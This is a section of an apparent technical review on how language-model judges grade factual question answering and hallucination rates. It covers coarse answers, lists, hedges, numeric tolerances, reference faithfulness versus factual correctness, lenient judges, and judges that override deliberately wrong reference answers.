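A judge can misidentify which part of an answer must match the reference. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember information about users, a linguist classified the errors that two judges made on 1,543 questions. The judges erred on 5.0% and 6.2% of the questions, and this mistake was the most common cause for both.

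### Dates and places

A coarse answer can be true but give the user almost no information. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could give it without seeing the name in the question. "Earth" is a trivial answer to "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" because it is true of everyone. They accept "England", which is not trivial, even though the dataset's reference answer is "Westcliff-on-Sea".

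The quiz rules of Li and colleagues are stricter. They reject "Europe" as the location of the Eiffel Tower if the reference answer is "France", but accept it if the reference answer is "Europe". By that rule, "London" is wrong if the reference answer is "Barbican Centre". Quiz organisers can reasonably require a particular level of detail because contestants are competing for points. The rule is harder to defend for measuring a hallucination rate, because "London" is true and the question does not ask for a building.

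Judges can reject a correct answer that is less specific than the reference. One of Feng and colleagues' questions asks where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The reference answer is Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne. Annotators who looked up the facts accepted "Melbourne", but the judge that saw only the reference answers rejected it. Verdicts on such answers are also unstable. When Feng and colleagues ran four graders twice on the same answers, intermediate verdicts such as "coarser" and "partial" were among the least likely to recur, while decisions between correct and incorrect were much more stable.

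Rejecting coarse answers particularly lowers the scores of models that give less specific answers when uncertain. Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils was born and got March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right. Their method samples several answers and returns the most specific statement the answers share, here "1958". When the evaluation accepted coarser answers, this method raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average. With ordinary generation, accepting coarser answers made little difference, because the models usually gave specific answers even when uncertain.

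The same example shows the risk of accepting answers more specific than the reference. Li and colleagues accept "August 3, 2009" if the reference answer is "2009", and such an answer usually adds information. But if a dataset stored only "1958" for Bils, a judge could accept all three of ChatGPT's false dates, because the reference answer wouldn't contradict them.

### Lists

When the correct answer is a list, the judge must first determine whether one item is enough or all are required. One is clearly enough for a question cited by Kamalloo and colleagues, "what is an example of a government monopoly in the United States?" The United States Postal Service is a correct answer, but the dataset does not list it. The question about the Warriors is less clear. If it requires every winning year, "2022" is incomplete, but so is the reference answer, which omits 2018 and 2022.

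A list can also be wrong because it adds an incorrect item. Li and colleagues reject "beetle and formicidae" where the reference answer is "beetle", because the second item, the ant family, is incorrect. But an added item can also fill a gap in the reference answer. Feng and colleagues found a question that asks for both the source and the end of a river, while the dataset stores only the end, so an answer that gives both is better than the reference answer.

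If the reference list is complete, a judge can grade items one at a time. *ListQA* (2026) compared its judge with human graders and found that they agreed on 92.8% of 3,313 list items from three models. The judge was a little too strict, scoring all three models slightly lower than the humans did.

### Hedges and corrected questions

To find the kinds of answer that SimpleQA's original judge graded unreliably, Haas and colleagues collected answers from several models and had the judge grade each one ten times at a temperature of 2.0, which makes its output much more random than usual. If the judge strongly favours one grade, it will still tend to return that grade every time, while a borderline answer will receive a mixture. They then read the answers with the most mixed grades.

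Four patterns recurred. Two concerned whether an answer was correct: answers that added information or corrected the question, and approximate numbers. The other two concerned whether the model had attempted an answer at all. In one, the model claimed that the information did not exist or was hard to find, and in the other it gave a soft refusal. For instance, when asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department (the reference answer is 7), one model replied that the show never gives an exact number but makes clear it was a long time.

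This test finds only answers that the judge grades inconsistently, so it misses consistent errors. If a judge rejects "London" ten times out of ten, the grades agree and nobody reviews them. Haas and colleagues also give no frequencies for the four patterns, so the test cannot provide an estimate of α.

The reply about the governor of Assam was one of these unstable cases. It names the right man but gives a later end date for his term than the question does. Haas and colleagues now instruct the judge to ignore corrections to the question unless they contradict the reference answer. This prevents a false rejection when the correction is true, but it also makes the judge overlook a false correction.

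The rule does not help if the premise is false and the reference answer depends on it. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) tests models with questions that contain deliberate errors, such as why David Trimble received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1999. He received it in 1998, and a good reply corrects the date. If an ordinary dataset contained the same mistake, the reference answer would give the reason for the prize. A model that replied only that Trimble won no prize in 1999 would be right, but the judge could well mark the answer as wrong or as not attempted.

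Evaluators mostly agree that a hedged reply should be graded like any other if it gives one definite answer, but they disagree about replies that offer several candidates. If a model says that Obama's daughters are either Malia and Sasha or Malia and Jackie, Haas and colleagues count the question as not attempted. The judge prompts in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) and *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) count such a reply as incorrect, so it raises the measured hallucination rate under those two rules only.

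Human fact-checkers may accept more answers than any of these rules would. When a grader had classed an answer as offering several candidates, Feng and colleagues' annotators judged it correct 69% of the time. Only about 2% of all answers were in this class, so the 69% figure is uncertain.

### Numbers and the last significant figure

SimpleQA's original prompt required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference answer is 8,282, which has four significant figures, both 8,333 and 8,280 would be marked wrong. The tolerance therefore depends on how the annotator wrote the number rather than on how precisely anyone could know it.

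The rule is ambiguous when the reference answer is a round number. Another question in the stress test asks how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The reference answer is 200, and the model answered 180. If 200 has one significant figure, 180 rounds to 200 and passes, but if it has three, 180 fails. The digits alone do not show how many are significant, which may be why the judge's grades varied.

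Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with an acceptable range, which they stored with each numeric reference answer. They classified 201 answers:

| Kind of number | Accepted margin | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50 and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 89 |
| Most quantities from 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 |
| Most quantities above 10,000 | About 5% | 12 |
| Codes, identifiers and data errors | Not applicable | 16 |

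A 1% margin around 8,282 runs from 8,199 to 8,365, so the answer 8,333 changed from incorrect to correct. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. The model attempts nearly every question, so its F-score is close to its share of correct answers, and the rise corresponds to about 20 more correct answers. Fewer than a hundred questions received a margin of 1% or 5%, so the ranges probably changed the grade on a substantial share of them.

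Some of these 20 or so answers may have been rightly rejected before. If exactly 8,282 volunteers served, the statement that 8,333 did is false, though close enough for most purposes. A harder case is a question that asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, but the new range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so the judge would accept an answer off by 100,000. The model's actual answer was only 46 visitors too low, and a much narrower range would have accepted it.

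The ranges also exclude some approximate answers. A 1% margin around 200 runs from 198 to 202, so it excludes 180. Strict marking is usually right for small whole numbers. For example, the answer to Feng and colleagues' question about which number on the Beaufort wind scale corresponds to a gale is 8, and their annotators rejected 9.

Judges make errors over units even when the amounts agree. Bulian and colleagues count "0.5–1.4 m" as equivalent to "50–140 cm" where the question does not specify a unit. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) checked 100 verdicts from each of three judges on school mathematics problems and reports that all the errors involved units. GPT-4o had a false-rejection rate of 10% and no false acceptances, while the smaller Gemma-2-27b had no false rejections and a false-acceptance rate of 15%.

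Some questions have no single target number. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a human marker accepted an estimate because it fell within a physically reasonable range, but the judges rejected it. The paper found that a reference answer did not help in such cases. The physics was already correct, and the judges accepted a narrower range of answers than the question allowed.

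### What remains after a judge replaces exact match

The most detailed count of these categories comes from Kamalloo and colleagues' study of 12 systems and 301 questions. The systems produced 1,490 different answers. Exact match missed 493 that human annotators considered correct, and the researchers sorted these by cause:

- 50.3% were semantically equivalent to a reference answer, including name variants, synonyms, and fuller or shorter phrasings.
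- 20.6% answered list questions.
- 15.0% were coarser or finer than the reference answer.
- About 14% involved ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers.

These shares leave almost nothing for numeric answers, which Kamalloo and colleagues treat as a separate category, because of the questions in Natural Questions and the category's strict definition. Numeric answers still matter in SimpleQA, where the ranges alone changed a leading model's score by two points.

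The researchers then gave the same answers to two language models as judges. InstructGPT still rejected 149 of the 493, and GPT-4 rejected 137. Both accepted most of the answers that exact match had rejected over wording, precision or numbers. They did much worse on lists, where each still rejected at least 50 of the 493. They did hardly better than exact match on ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers, where exact match had rejected about 70 correct answers.

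Lists and data faults made up roughly 120 of the 137 to 149 remaining rejections, or about four fifths, compared with a little over a third of exact match's errors. A judge that understands paraphrases better would remove few of the remaining errors, because most come from facts that the reference answer omits or gets wrong.

A few errors were unrelated to near misses. GPT-4 rejected "Jermaine Jackson" although the dataset listed that exact name, apparently because it relied more on its own memory. Thakur and colleagues likewise found that many judges sometimes rejected answers copied word for word from the reference list. GPT-4 also replied "No, the candidate is correct" to two correct answers.

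Newer judges show the same pattern. Feng and colleagues checked 624 verdicts from a judge that labels answers correct or incorrect. They found 66 false rejections, most involving incomplete reference answers, and 5 false acceptances. On a fresh sample, the judge's false-rejection rate was about 20% and its false-acceptance rate about 3%. Half of this sample came from answers that the dataset marks as incorrect, so it contains unusually many correct answers that the references miss. The false-rejection rate in an ordinary batch would probably be lower.

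Checks that compare a judge with people often report far better results. *Why Don't You Know?* found agreement of 98% or more, but its human annotator followed the same guidelines as the judge. If "X or Y" is incorrect under those guidelines, both will reject that answer and agree perfectly, even if X and Y are both true.

Feng and colleagues rechecked a sample of answers that Wang and colleagues' human annotators had labelled using reference answers. The new annotators saw only the question and the answer, and looked up the facts themselves. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers labelled "incorrect" were factually correct, and about 4% of those labelled "correct" were false.

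## How do the judge's instructions and the choice of judge change the label?

Whether a judge should accept a near miss depends on what the evaluator wants the label to measure. The reply that names Wout Weghorst and adds the minutes of his goals fails if the reference answer must support everything in it (reference faithfulness), but passes if it only has to avoid false statements (factual correctness). Papers use the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure.

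### Two criteria behind one label

To define the criteria, Valjakka and colleagues treat an answer a as a collection of claims c and compare each claim with the set R of reference answers. R ⊨ c means that the reference answers give enough evidence for the claim, R ⊭ c that they do not, and R ⊨ ¬c that they contradict it. A value of 1 means "hallucinated":

y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains any claim c for which R ⊭ c, and 0 otherwise

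y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific, checkable claim c that is false, and 0 otherwise

The formulas differ because a reference answer can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. "Wout Weghorst" gives no evidence that he scored in the 83rd minute, and none against it. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish four cases, shown here with the football question:

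| Model's answer | Content | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wout Weghorst | Correct answer alone | 0 | 0 |
| Wout Weghorst, who scored in the 12th minute | Correct answer with a false addition | 1 | 1 |
| Virgil van Dijk | Wrong answer | 1 | 1 |
| Wout Weghorst, who scored in the 83rd minute | Correct answer with a true addition | 1 | 0 |

The criteria give different labels in only one of these four cases, the true addition. If the reference answer is sound, every factually incorrect answer is also unfaithful to the reference. A judge that applied reference faithfulness perfectly would therefore never accept a false answer, but it would reject every correct answer that adds to the reference. When the goal is factual correctness, this judge could overstate the hallucination rate but never understate it.

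A refusal or a vague reply gets a y_fact of 0 as long as it contains no specific falsehood, so y_fact does not measure whether the model answered the question. A true claim that contradicts a wrong reference answer gets 1, because the first condition relies on the reference being correct.

Reference faithfulness is often the right criterion for other tasks, as Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge. If a model summarises a document, a true fact from elsewhere does not belong in the summary. *RUMBA*, the Russian benchmark of conversational memory, contains a more extreme case, in which some users ask the assistant to forget something they said earlier. The correct reply to a later question about it is that there is no such information, so an assistant that repeats the deleted fact fails even though the fact is true.

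### Seven judges and two prompts

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the criterion matters on 300 questions, about a third each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled all of them for factual correctness, and a second independently labelled 300.

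The two annotators gave the same label to 271 of those 300 answers, or 90.3%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's κ:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall share of each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators reached κ = 0.808, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.729 to 0.879, which implies that they would have agreed on about half the answers by chance.

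Seven language models then judged all 900 answers with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support, and forbids outside knowledge. The factual prompt defines it as a claim that contradicts the reference answer or itself, or that gets a specific detail wrong. It also tells the judge that "absent from reference" does not mean "contradicted by reference", and gives it a five-question decision tree. A third prompt added more branches to the tree but did not consistently improve on the factual prompt.

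The table combines the answers of all three models, with rates calculated from the published error counts. Human annotators labeled 44.6% of the answers as hallucinated. Each cell gives the result for the faithfulness prompt, then the result for the factual prompt.

| Judge | Measured hallucination rate (%) | False rejections, α (%) | False acceptances, β (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 → 47.8 | 76.4 → 15.2 | 1.0 → 11.7 |
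| GPT-5-mini | 71.2 → 43.7 | 51.1 → 11.6 | 3.7 → 16.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.1 → 41.8 | 34.5 → 13.0 | 12.5 → 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.1 → 44.1 | 16.8 → 10.8 | 10.7 → 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 41.6 | 55.7 → 19.0 | 12.0 → 30.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.9 → 35.1 | 36.3 → 10.2 | 15.2 → 33.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.6 → 18.6 | 43.3 → 5.2 | 26.9 → 64.8 |

GPT-5.4 gave the most extreme result when it judged Mistral-7B's answers. The human annotator labelled 51.0% of them as hallucinated. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 99.0% as hallucinated and accepted only three of the 147 correct answers. With the factual prompt, the same judge labelled 58.7% of the same answers as hallucinated.

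This case also shows why raw agreement is a poor guide to a judge's quality. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human on 52% of Mistral-7B's answers. A rater that calls 99% of answers hallucinated would agree with the human by chance on 0.99 × 0.51 + 0.01 × 0.49 = 51% of them, so κ is only 0.02.

Claude Opus 4.7's rate barely changed on the same answers from Mistral-7B, at 54.3% with the faithfulness prompt and 52.3% with the factual one. GPT-5.4 arguably followed the faithfulness prompt more closely, because that prompt counts *any* unsupported claim and Claude apparently accepted true elaborations that it should have rejected under that prompt. Claude's smaller change therefore does not show that it was the better judge. Valjakka and colleagues did not investigate why the two models differ, and they had no human labels for reference faithfulness to show which model applied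 that criterion more accurately.

As an example of literal application, the researchers used a model trained for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. They gave it the reference answer as the premise and the answer being judged as the conclusion. At the standard threshold, it rejected 468 of the 499 correct answers and accepted only six wrong ones.

Llama-3-8B had the opposite problem and accepted almost two thirds of the wrong answers with the factual prompt. All seven judges passed a check on six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition and one with a false addition, so Llama-3-8B did not simply misunderstand the instructions. Real answers are longer and less tidy than these cases. Llama-3-8B may also lack the knowledge to recognise false details, which it needs for the factual prompt but not for the faithfulness prompt.

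The factual prompt also has a drawback for the other judges, since β rose for all seven. With this prompt, false rejections and false acceptances roughly cancelled out for the four larger commercial judges, so their measured rates came within four points of the human rate. Still, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each labelled 12% to 14% of the answers differently from the human. The second annotator disagreed with the first on 9.7% of the answers they both labelled, so some of these apparent judge errors may be errors or debatable decisions by the first annotator.

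### Criterion, format and elaboration

The two main prompts differ in format as well as criterion. The faithfulness prompt is a short definition, while the factual prompt has rules and a decision tree. To separate these effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a short version of the factual prompt. GPT-5-mini then judged all 900 answers with each of the four prompts in a fresh run.

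| Criterion | Format | κ with the human labels | False-rejection rate α (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | Short | 0.409 | 53.3 |
| Reference faithfulness | Structured | 0.305 | 63.5 |
| Factual correctness | Short | 0.714 | 12.0 |
| Factual correctness | Structured | 0.739 | 11.2 |

Changing the criterion changed the labels of 29.6% of the answers when the prompts were short and 34.2% when they were structured. Changing only the format of the factual prompt changed 4.3% of the labels, and the gain in κ was too small to distinguish from chance. A decision tree made the faithfulness prompt perform worse against the human standard, perhaps because it made GPT-5-mini apply the criterion more thoroughly.

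The short factual prompt uses one sentence to define a hallucination and another to exclude true information that is absent from the reference answer. An evaluator can therefore get most of the benefit with a short prompt. However, both faithfulness prompts also forbid outside knowledge and neither factual prompt does, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the criterion from the effect of allowing that knowledge. Probably no experiment could separate them completely, because a judge needs outside knowledge to check an addition that the reference answer does not mention.

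A second control tested whether elaborations cause the false rejections. The researchers took the 140 answers that both annotators had labelled as not hallucinated and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one down to its core using only deletions. One answer was that the River Yarra flows through the city of Melbourne, "which is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria". The shortened version ended at "Melbourne", the reference answer.

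People checked the shortened answers and discarded two in which the core answer had changed. In the remaining 138, the average length fell from 48.4 to 15.6 words. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five answers changed from rejected to accepted, and four changed the other way.

Elaborations therefore caused more than half of the false rejections in this sample. They may have caused some of the rest, because the people who checked the shortened answers had instructions to ignore any elaborations that remained. The "core" answers still averaged nearly 16 words, and many were much longer than a reference answer such as "Melbourne".

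Longer answers were harder to judge, even with the factual prompt. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the first annotator on 4–5% of answers of at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A longer answer contains more claims that either the judge or the annotator can get wrong. A length limit had cut off 258 of the 900 answers, most of them replies to TruthfulQA questions, and the three judges disagreed with the annotator on 20–23% of the truncated answers.

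The size of the effect may differ on other benchmarks. All the questions were in English with short reference answers, the three answering models were small, and the main results rest on one annotator's labels. Both controls used only GPT-5-mini as the judge. The effect also depends on how much a model elaborates, so an unsuitable criterion should matter less on a benchmark that asks for an answer of a few words. The direction of the effect is well supported. All seven judges rejected fewer correct answers with the factual prompt, and for GPT-5-mini, κ rose on all three datasets and for all three answering models.

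### A correct answer with a false detail

Evaluators who judge factual correctness can still differ in how much of the answer they check. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and replies "Paris, founded in 1887". Valjakka and colleagues use this example in their instructions to annotators and count the answer as hallucinated because the date is false. SimpleQA Verified's judge prompt includes an instruction to ignore extra information that does not contradict the reference answer, so under that rule the same answer is correct.

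Thakur and colleagues use the stricter rule. Their annotators accepted answers with more information than the question requested, unless the extra information was incorrect. This rule fits better if a hallucination rate is meant to measure how often a model states falsehoods, because an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital but says it was founded in 1887 still gives the reader false information.

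SimpleQA Verified's rule is better suited to testing whether a model can recall one particular fact. A judge can apply it without checking the additional details in an answer, so the verdict depends less on the judge's own knowledge. The rule also treats models that give short and long answers more equally. Suppose a model always gives the right core answer and adds five details, each with an independent 5% chance of being false. Under the stricter rule, which counts an answer as hallucinated if any detail is false, its hallucination rate is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. A model that gives only the core answer has a rate of zero, although it may make just as many errors when asked for the same details.

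No judge prompt can settle this disagreement, because the two rules measure different things. A single binary label either treats a wrong founding date the same as a wrong capital or ignores it. An evaluator could avoid this choice by recording two labels, one for the core answer and one for the additions.

The two rules also require the judge to have different information. For a *RUMBA* question such as "What do I like about my job?", the facts exist only in the user's conversations with the assistant, which average about 340,000 characters in the Russian version. A judge given only the question, the reference answer and the model's reply can check whether the core answer matches, but not whether an added detail about the job is true. It would also need the relevant conversations to apply the stricter rule. The overall error rates of *RUMBA*'s two judges do not separate errors about the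 core answer from errors about additions.

### Judges that accept too much

Thakur and colleagues found that many judges are too lenient and accept wrong answers. They had nine models answer 400 TriviaQA questions and compared human labels with the verdicts of eleven language models and two string-matching rules. They told the chat models among the nine to answer in a few words, which probably left fewer elaborations for a strict judge to reject.

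Thakur and colleagues measured agreement with Scott's π instead of Cohen's κ. The formula is the same, but π calculates chance agreement from the average of the two raters' label shares, whereas κ uses each rater's own shares. They argue that κ therefore adjusts for a difference between the raters that the evaluator wants to measure. For GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt on Mistral-7B's answers, the two raters' average share of "hallucinated" labels is 75%, so chance agreement under π is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. This gives a π of −0.28, compared with a κ of 0.02. The two measures are nearly the same when the raters use the labels in similar proportions.

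Individual humans reached a π of 0.96 with the majority human verdict. The three best judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B, reached 0.87 or 0.88, and the accuracy scores they gave still differed from the human scores by up to five points. Even some judges that agreed with humans on more than 90% of answers gave scores more than ten points off.

To estimate the direction of the errors, Thakur and colleagues assume that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise guesses, answering "correct" with probability P₊. A P₊ above 0.5 means that the judge tends to accept answers when it is unsure. On this model, α = (1 − P_c)(1 − P₊) and β = (1 − P_c)P₊, which gives these estimates:

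| Judge | P_c | P₊ | Implied α (%) | Implied β (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 4 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 4 | 26 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0 | 34 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 26 | 6 |

All the judges except JudgeLM, a model trained specifically to judge, lean towards acceptance, though the evidence for this is stronger for the weaker judges than for the best ones. Thakur and colleagues also report that well-aligned judges tended to make more false rejections than false acceptances in absolute numbers. This is compatible with a higher β if most answers are correct, because α then applies to many more answers than β. More than about 69% of the answers would have to be correct for GPT-4 Turbo, which is plausible, and more than about 90% for Llama-3 70B, which is hard to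 believe when several of the models that gave the answers are small. The guessing model is probably too simple for the strongest judges.

The best judges were good at recognising plainly wrong answers but weaker on partly correct ones. On one model's answers, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of those that named a wrong person or thing, and Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6%. When an answer left out some of the required names, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 80% and Llama-3 70B 60%, though there were few such cases.

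Some of this leniency depends on the standard the human annotators followed, as with the Tudor monarchs named without numbers. Thakur and colleagues' annotators had to mark "December" as incorrect if the reference answer was "December 20", whereas Valjakka and colleagues' annotators would not have called it a hallucination. The two studies' error rates are therefore not directly comparable, even where they tested related judges.

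Other false acceptances are wrong by any standard. Thakur and colleagues replaced the models' answers with the single word "Yes" or "Sure", which answered none of the questions. Several judges, notably Llama-2 70B, accepted a substantial number of these replies. The researchers suspect that a judge faced with an irrelevant reply may evaluate one of the reference answers instead, but did not test this. The same judges had little trouble rejecting a reply that only repeated the question.

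Thakur and colleagues compared four prompts of 45 to 301 tokens, ranging from a bare request for a verdict to detailed guidelines with examples. The three best judges improved only slightly with more guidance, while the others agreed less with humans as the instructions grew longer. This is consistent with the later study, where Llama-3-8B's κ fell on two of the three sets of answers with the factual prompt.

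A biased judge may still rank models well if its bias is similar for all of them. In Thakur and colleagues' study, Mistral 7B and a rule that checks whether the reply contains the reference answer had π values of only 0.66 and 0.64, but their rankings of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98 and 0.99.

When a judge's bias varies between the models it grades, it can reverse their ranking, as happened with Llama-3-8B. By Valjakka and colleagues' human labels, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest hallucination rate (38.0%), followed by Llama-3-8B (44.7%) and Mistral-7B (51.0%). With the factual prompt, the Llama-3-8B judge's labels gave rates of 22.3% for Gemma-2-9B, 20.7% for its own answers and 12.7% for Mistral-7B.

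## What does a judge do when the reference answer is wrong?

A judge that follows a wrong reference answer, such as van Dijk in the football example, produces wrong labels. A judge can avoid these errors by relying on what it learned in training instead, but it will then produce wrong labels when the reference answer is right and its knowledge is wrong. Overriding the reference answer therefore helps only if the judge is right more often than the reference answers on the questions where they disagree.

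This condition is harder to meet than it may seem. Suppose that 3% of a dataset's reference answers are wrong, and that the judge would confidently give the correct answer to half of those questions and a wrong answer to 5% of the questions with sound references. If it overrode the dataset in all these cases, it would repair labels on 1.5% of all questions and damage them on 4.85%, so about three quarters of its overrides would be mistakes. A larger share would be correct for a dataset with many errors in a field where the judge is accurate.

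### Thirteen judges and deliberately wrong reference answers

In an experiment from January 2026, researchers measured how readily judges override a reference answer by making it wrong on purpose. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (a version of Natural Questions without the documents), SciQ (science questions) and PopQA (questions about well-known and obscure subjects), and 452 from FreshQA, some of whose answers change over time. They replaced each stored answer with a false one in two main ways:

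- A random swap used another answer of the same type. The number of University of California campuses changed from 10 to 126, and Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changed from Shere Khan to the actor Bing Russell.
- A plausible swap used a believable alternative written by GPT-5. For example, Iceland was now made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

GPT-4o then wrote two full replies to each question, one giving the original answer and one the replacement. The judges graded both replies against both reference answers, using SimpleQA's judge prompt. The expected verdict was "correct" if the reply matched the reference answer and "incorrect" if it did not, even when the reference answer was false. The researchers measured the effect of the swap as an accuracy gap:

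gap = ½[A(o, o) + A(o, s)] − ½[A(s, o) + A(s, s)]

Here A(r, c) is the share of expected verdicts when the reference answer is r and the reply gives answer c. The original answer is o, and the swapped one is s. A judge that always followed the reference answer would have a gap of zero.

On NQ-Open with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.3%, while GPT-5's fell only from 98.4% to 95.7%. The average over two kinds of reply hides a large difference between them. The table shows results for seven of the thirteen judges on NQ-Open with false reference answers. Each cell lists the result for random swaps first, then plausible swaps. The gaps for some judges are calculated from the published accuracies.

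| Judge | Accuracy gap (points) | True answers rejected (%) | False answers accepted if they match the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 → 13 | 91.7 → 96.6 | 26.8 → 71.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 → 11 | 91.8 → 93.9 | 50.3 → 80.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 → 1 | 92.6 → 97.0 | 98.7 → 99.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 → 3 | 94.5 → 94.8 | 45.3 → 94.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24 → 5 | 64.6 → 73.4 | 74.9 → 99.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29 → 6 | 88.7 → 83.7 | 50.6 → 96.0 |
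| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 8 → 2 | 83.6 → 93.8 | 98.2 → 99.3 |

The third column matters most for hallucination rates because it shows how the judge grades true answers when the reference is wrong. GPT-4o rejected 91.7% of these answers with random swaps and 96.6% with plausible ones. Despite its large gap, it therefore graded at most 8.3% and 3.4% of them as correct, since some may have been graded "not attempted".

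Most of GPT-4o's gap comes from the last column. With random swaps, it accepted only 26.8% of the replies that repeated the false reference answer. The other 73.2% count as failures in the experiment because the prompt required the judge to accept them. But it is factually correct to reject the claim that Bing Russell is Mowgli's main enemy. GPT-5 followed the reference answer much more consistently, so a larger share of its labels were false.

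The difference between the two columns may come from the grading rule. A judge that accepts a true answer contradicting the reference answer has to ignore a mismatch that the prompt tells it to penalize. Rejecting a false answer that matches the reference only requires the judge to add its own condition that the answer must also be true. The researchers did not test this explanation.

When a judge accepts a true answer that contradicts a false reference answer, it may be lenient about mismatches rather than drawing on its own knowledge. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted or left ungraded 35.4% of the true answers that contradicted a randomly swapped reference answer. But it also failed to reject 11.9% of false answers when the reference answer was the original one, so it was lenient in general. The 23.5-point difference better estimates how often the truth of the answer changed its verdict. For GPT-4o,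 the same subtraction gives about 7 points with random swaps and 2 with plausible ones.

### Why judges override the reference answer

The researchers attribute the gap to a conflict between the reference answer and what the judge learned in training. In their most direct test, they asked each judge the questions, picked those on which its answer differed from the reference answer, and made the judge's answer the new reference. For the word that means separation of church and state, GPT-4o's "secularism" replaced "separationism". With these replacements the gap almost disappeared, so a changed reference answer caused the problem only when it conflicted with the judge's own answer.

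The gap also depended on how famous the replacement was. Judges departed from the new reference answer more often when it was a well-known person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, than when it was someone obscure. This fits the explanation, but it does not show which knowledge the judge used. A judge could reject Johnson using the fact that John Hurt played the part, or using enough information about Johnson's films to rule him out.

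Results for different kinds of fact show the same pattern. On FreshQA, the gap was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, where a model's training data is more likely to be sparse or contradictory. GPT-4o's gap was larger on SciQ (48.7 points) than on NQ-Open (37.3 points), and its own answers differed from the stored ones less often on SciQ (about 10% of questions, compared with 33% on NQ-Open).

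GPT-4o usually accepted a reply that matched the reference, even when its own answer was different. It disagreed with the dataset's answer on a third of the NQ-Open questions, but when the reference was unchanged, it rejected only 5.5% of the replies that gave that answer. Some of the disagreements were probably alternative correct answers. In other cases, GPT-4o may have favored its own answer only weakly and so accepted the dataset's. An absurd reference answer such as Bing Russell is much more clearly wrong.

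### Does a more capable judge help?

According to the researchers, the problem persists at every model scale, including across sizes within a model family. With random swaps on NQ-Open, Llama-3.1 had a gap of 31 points with 8 billion parameters and 28 points with 70 billion, while Qwen-2.5 had a gap of 24 points with both 7 billion and 72 billion.

More capable judges do not always have larger gaps. GPT-5, a reasoning model, had a gap less than a tenth of GPT-4o's. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before it answers had a gap of 8 points, compared with 29 for the ordinary version. Training a model to reason may therefore help it separate whether an answer is true from whether it matches the reference answer. However, three reasoning models are too few to establish this, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways.

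SciQ is a counterexample. With random swaps, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B had a gap of 40 points there, hardly better than the 44 points of its ordinary version. But the two models departed from the reference answer in opposite ways, which an evaluator who saw only the gap would miss. The ordinary version mostly withheld credit from false answers that matched the reference, accepting only 18.3% of them, but it also rejected 91.2% of the true answers. The reasoning version mostly gave credit to true answers, rejecting just 24.0% of them, but it accepted 92.7% of the matching false ones.

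Asking an ordinary model to write out its reasoning had a less consistent effect. GPT-4o's gap shrank on all four datasets with plausible swaps, but grew on three of them with random swaps, rising from 48.7 to 66.2 points on SciQ. The researchers read 50 of the explanations in which this request had changed an expected verdict into an unexpected one, and all 50 appealed to outside knowledge. In its explanation about Mowgli, GPT-4o labeled the reference answer wrong, gave Shere Khan as the right answer and marked the reply incorrect.

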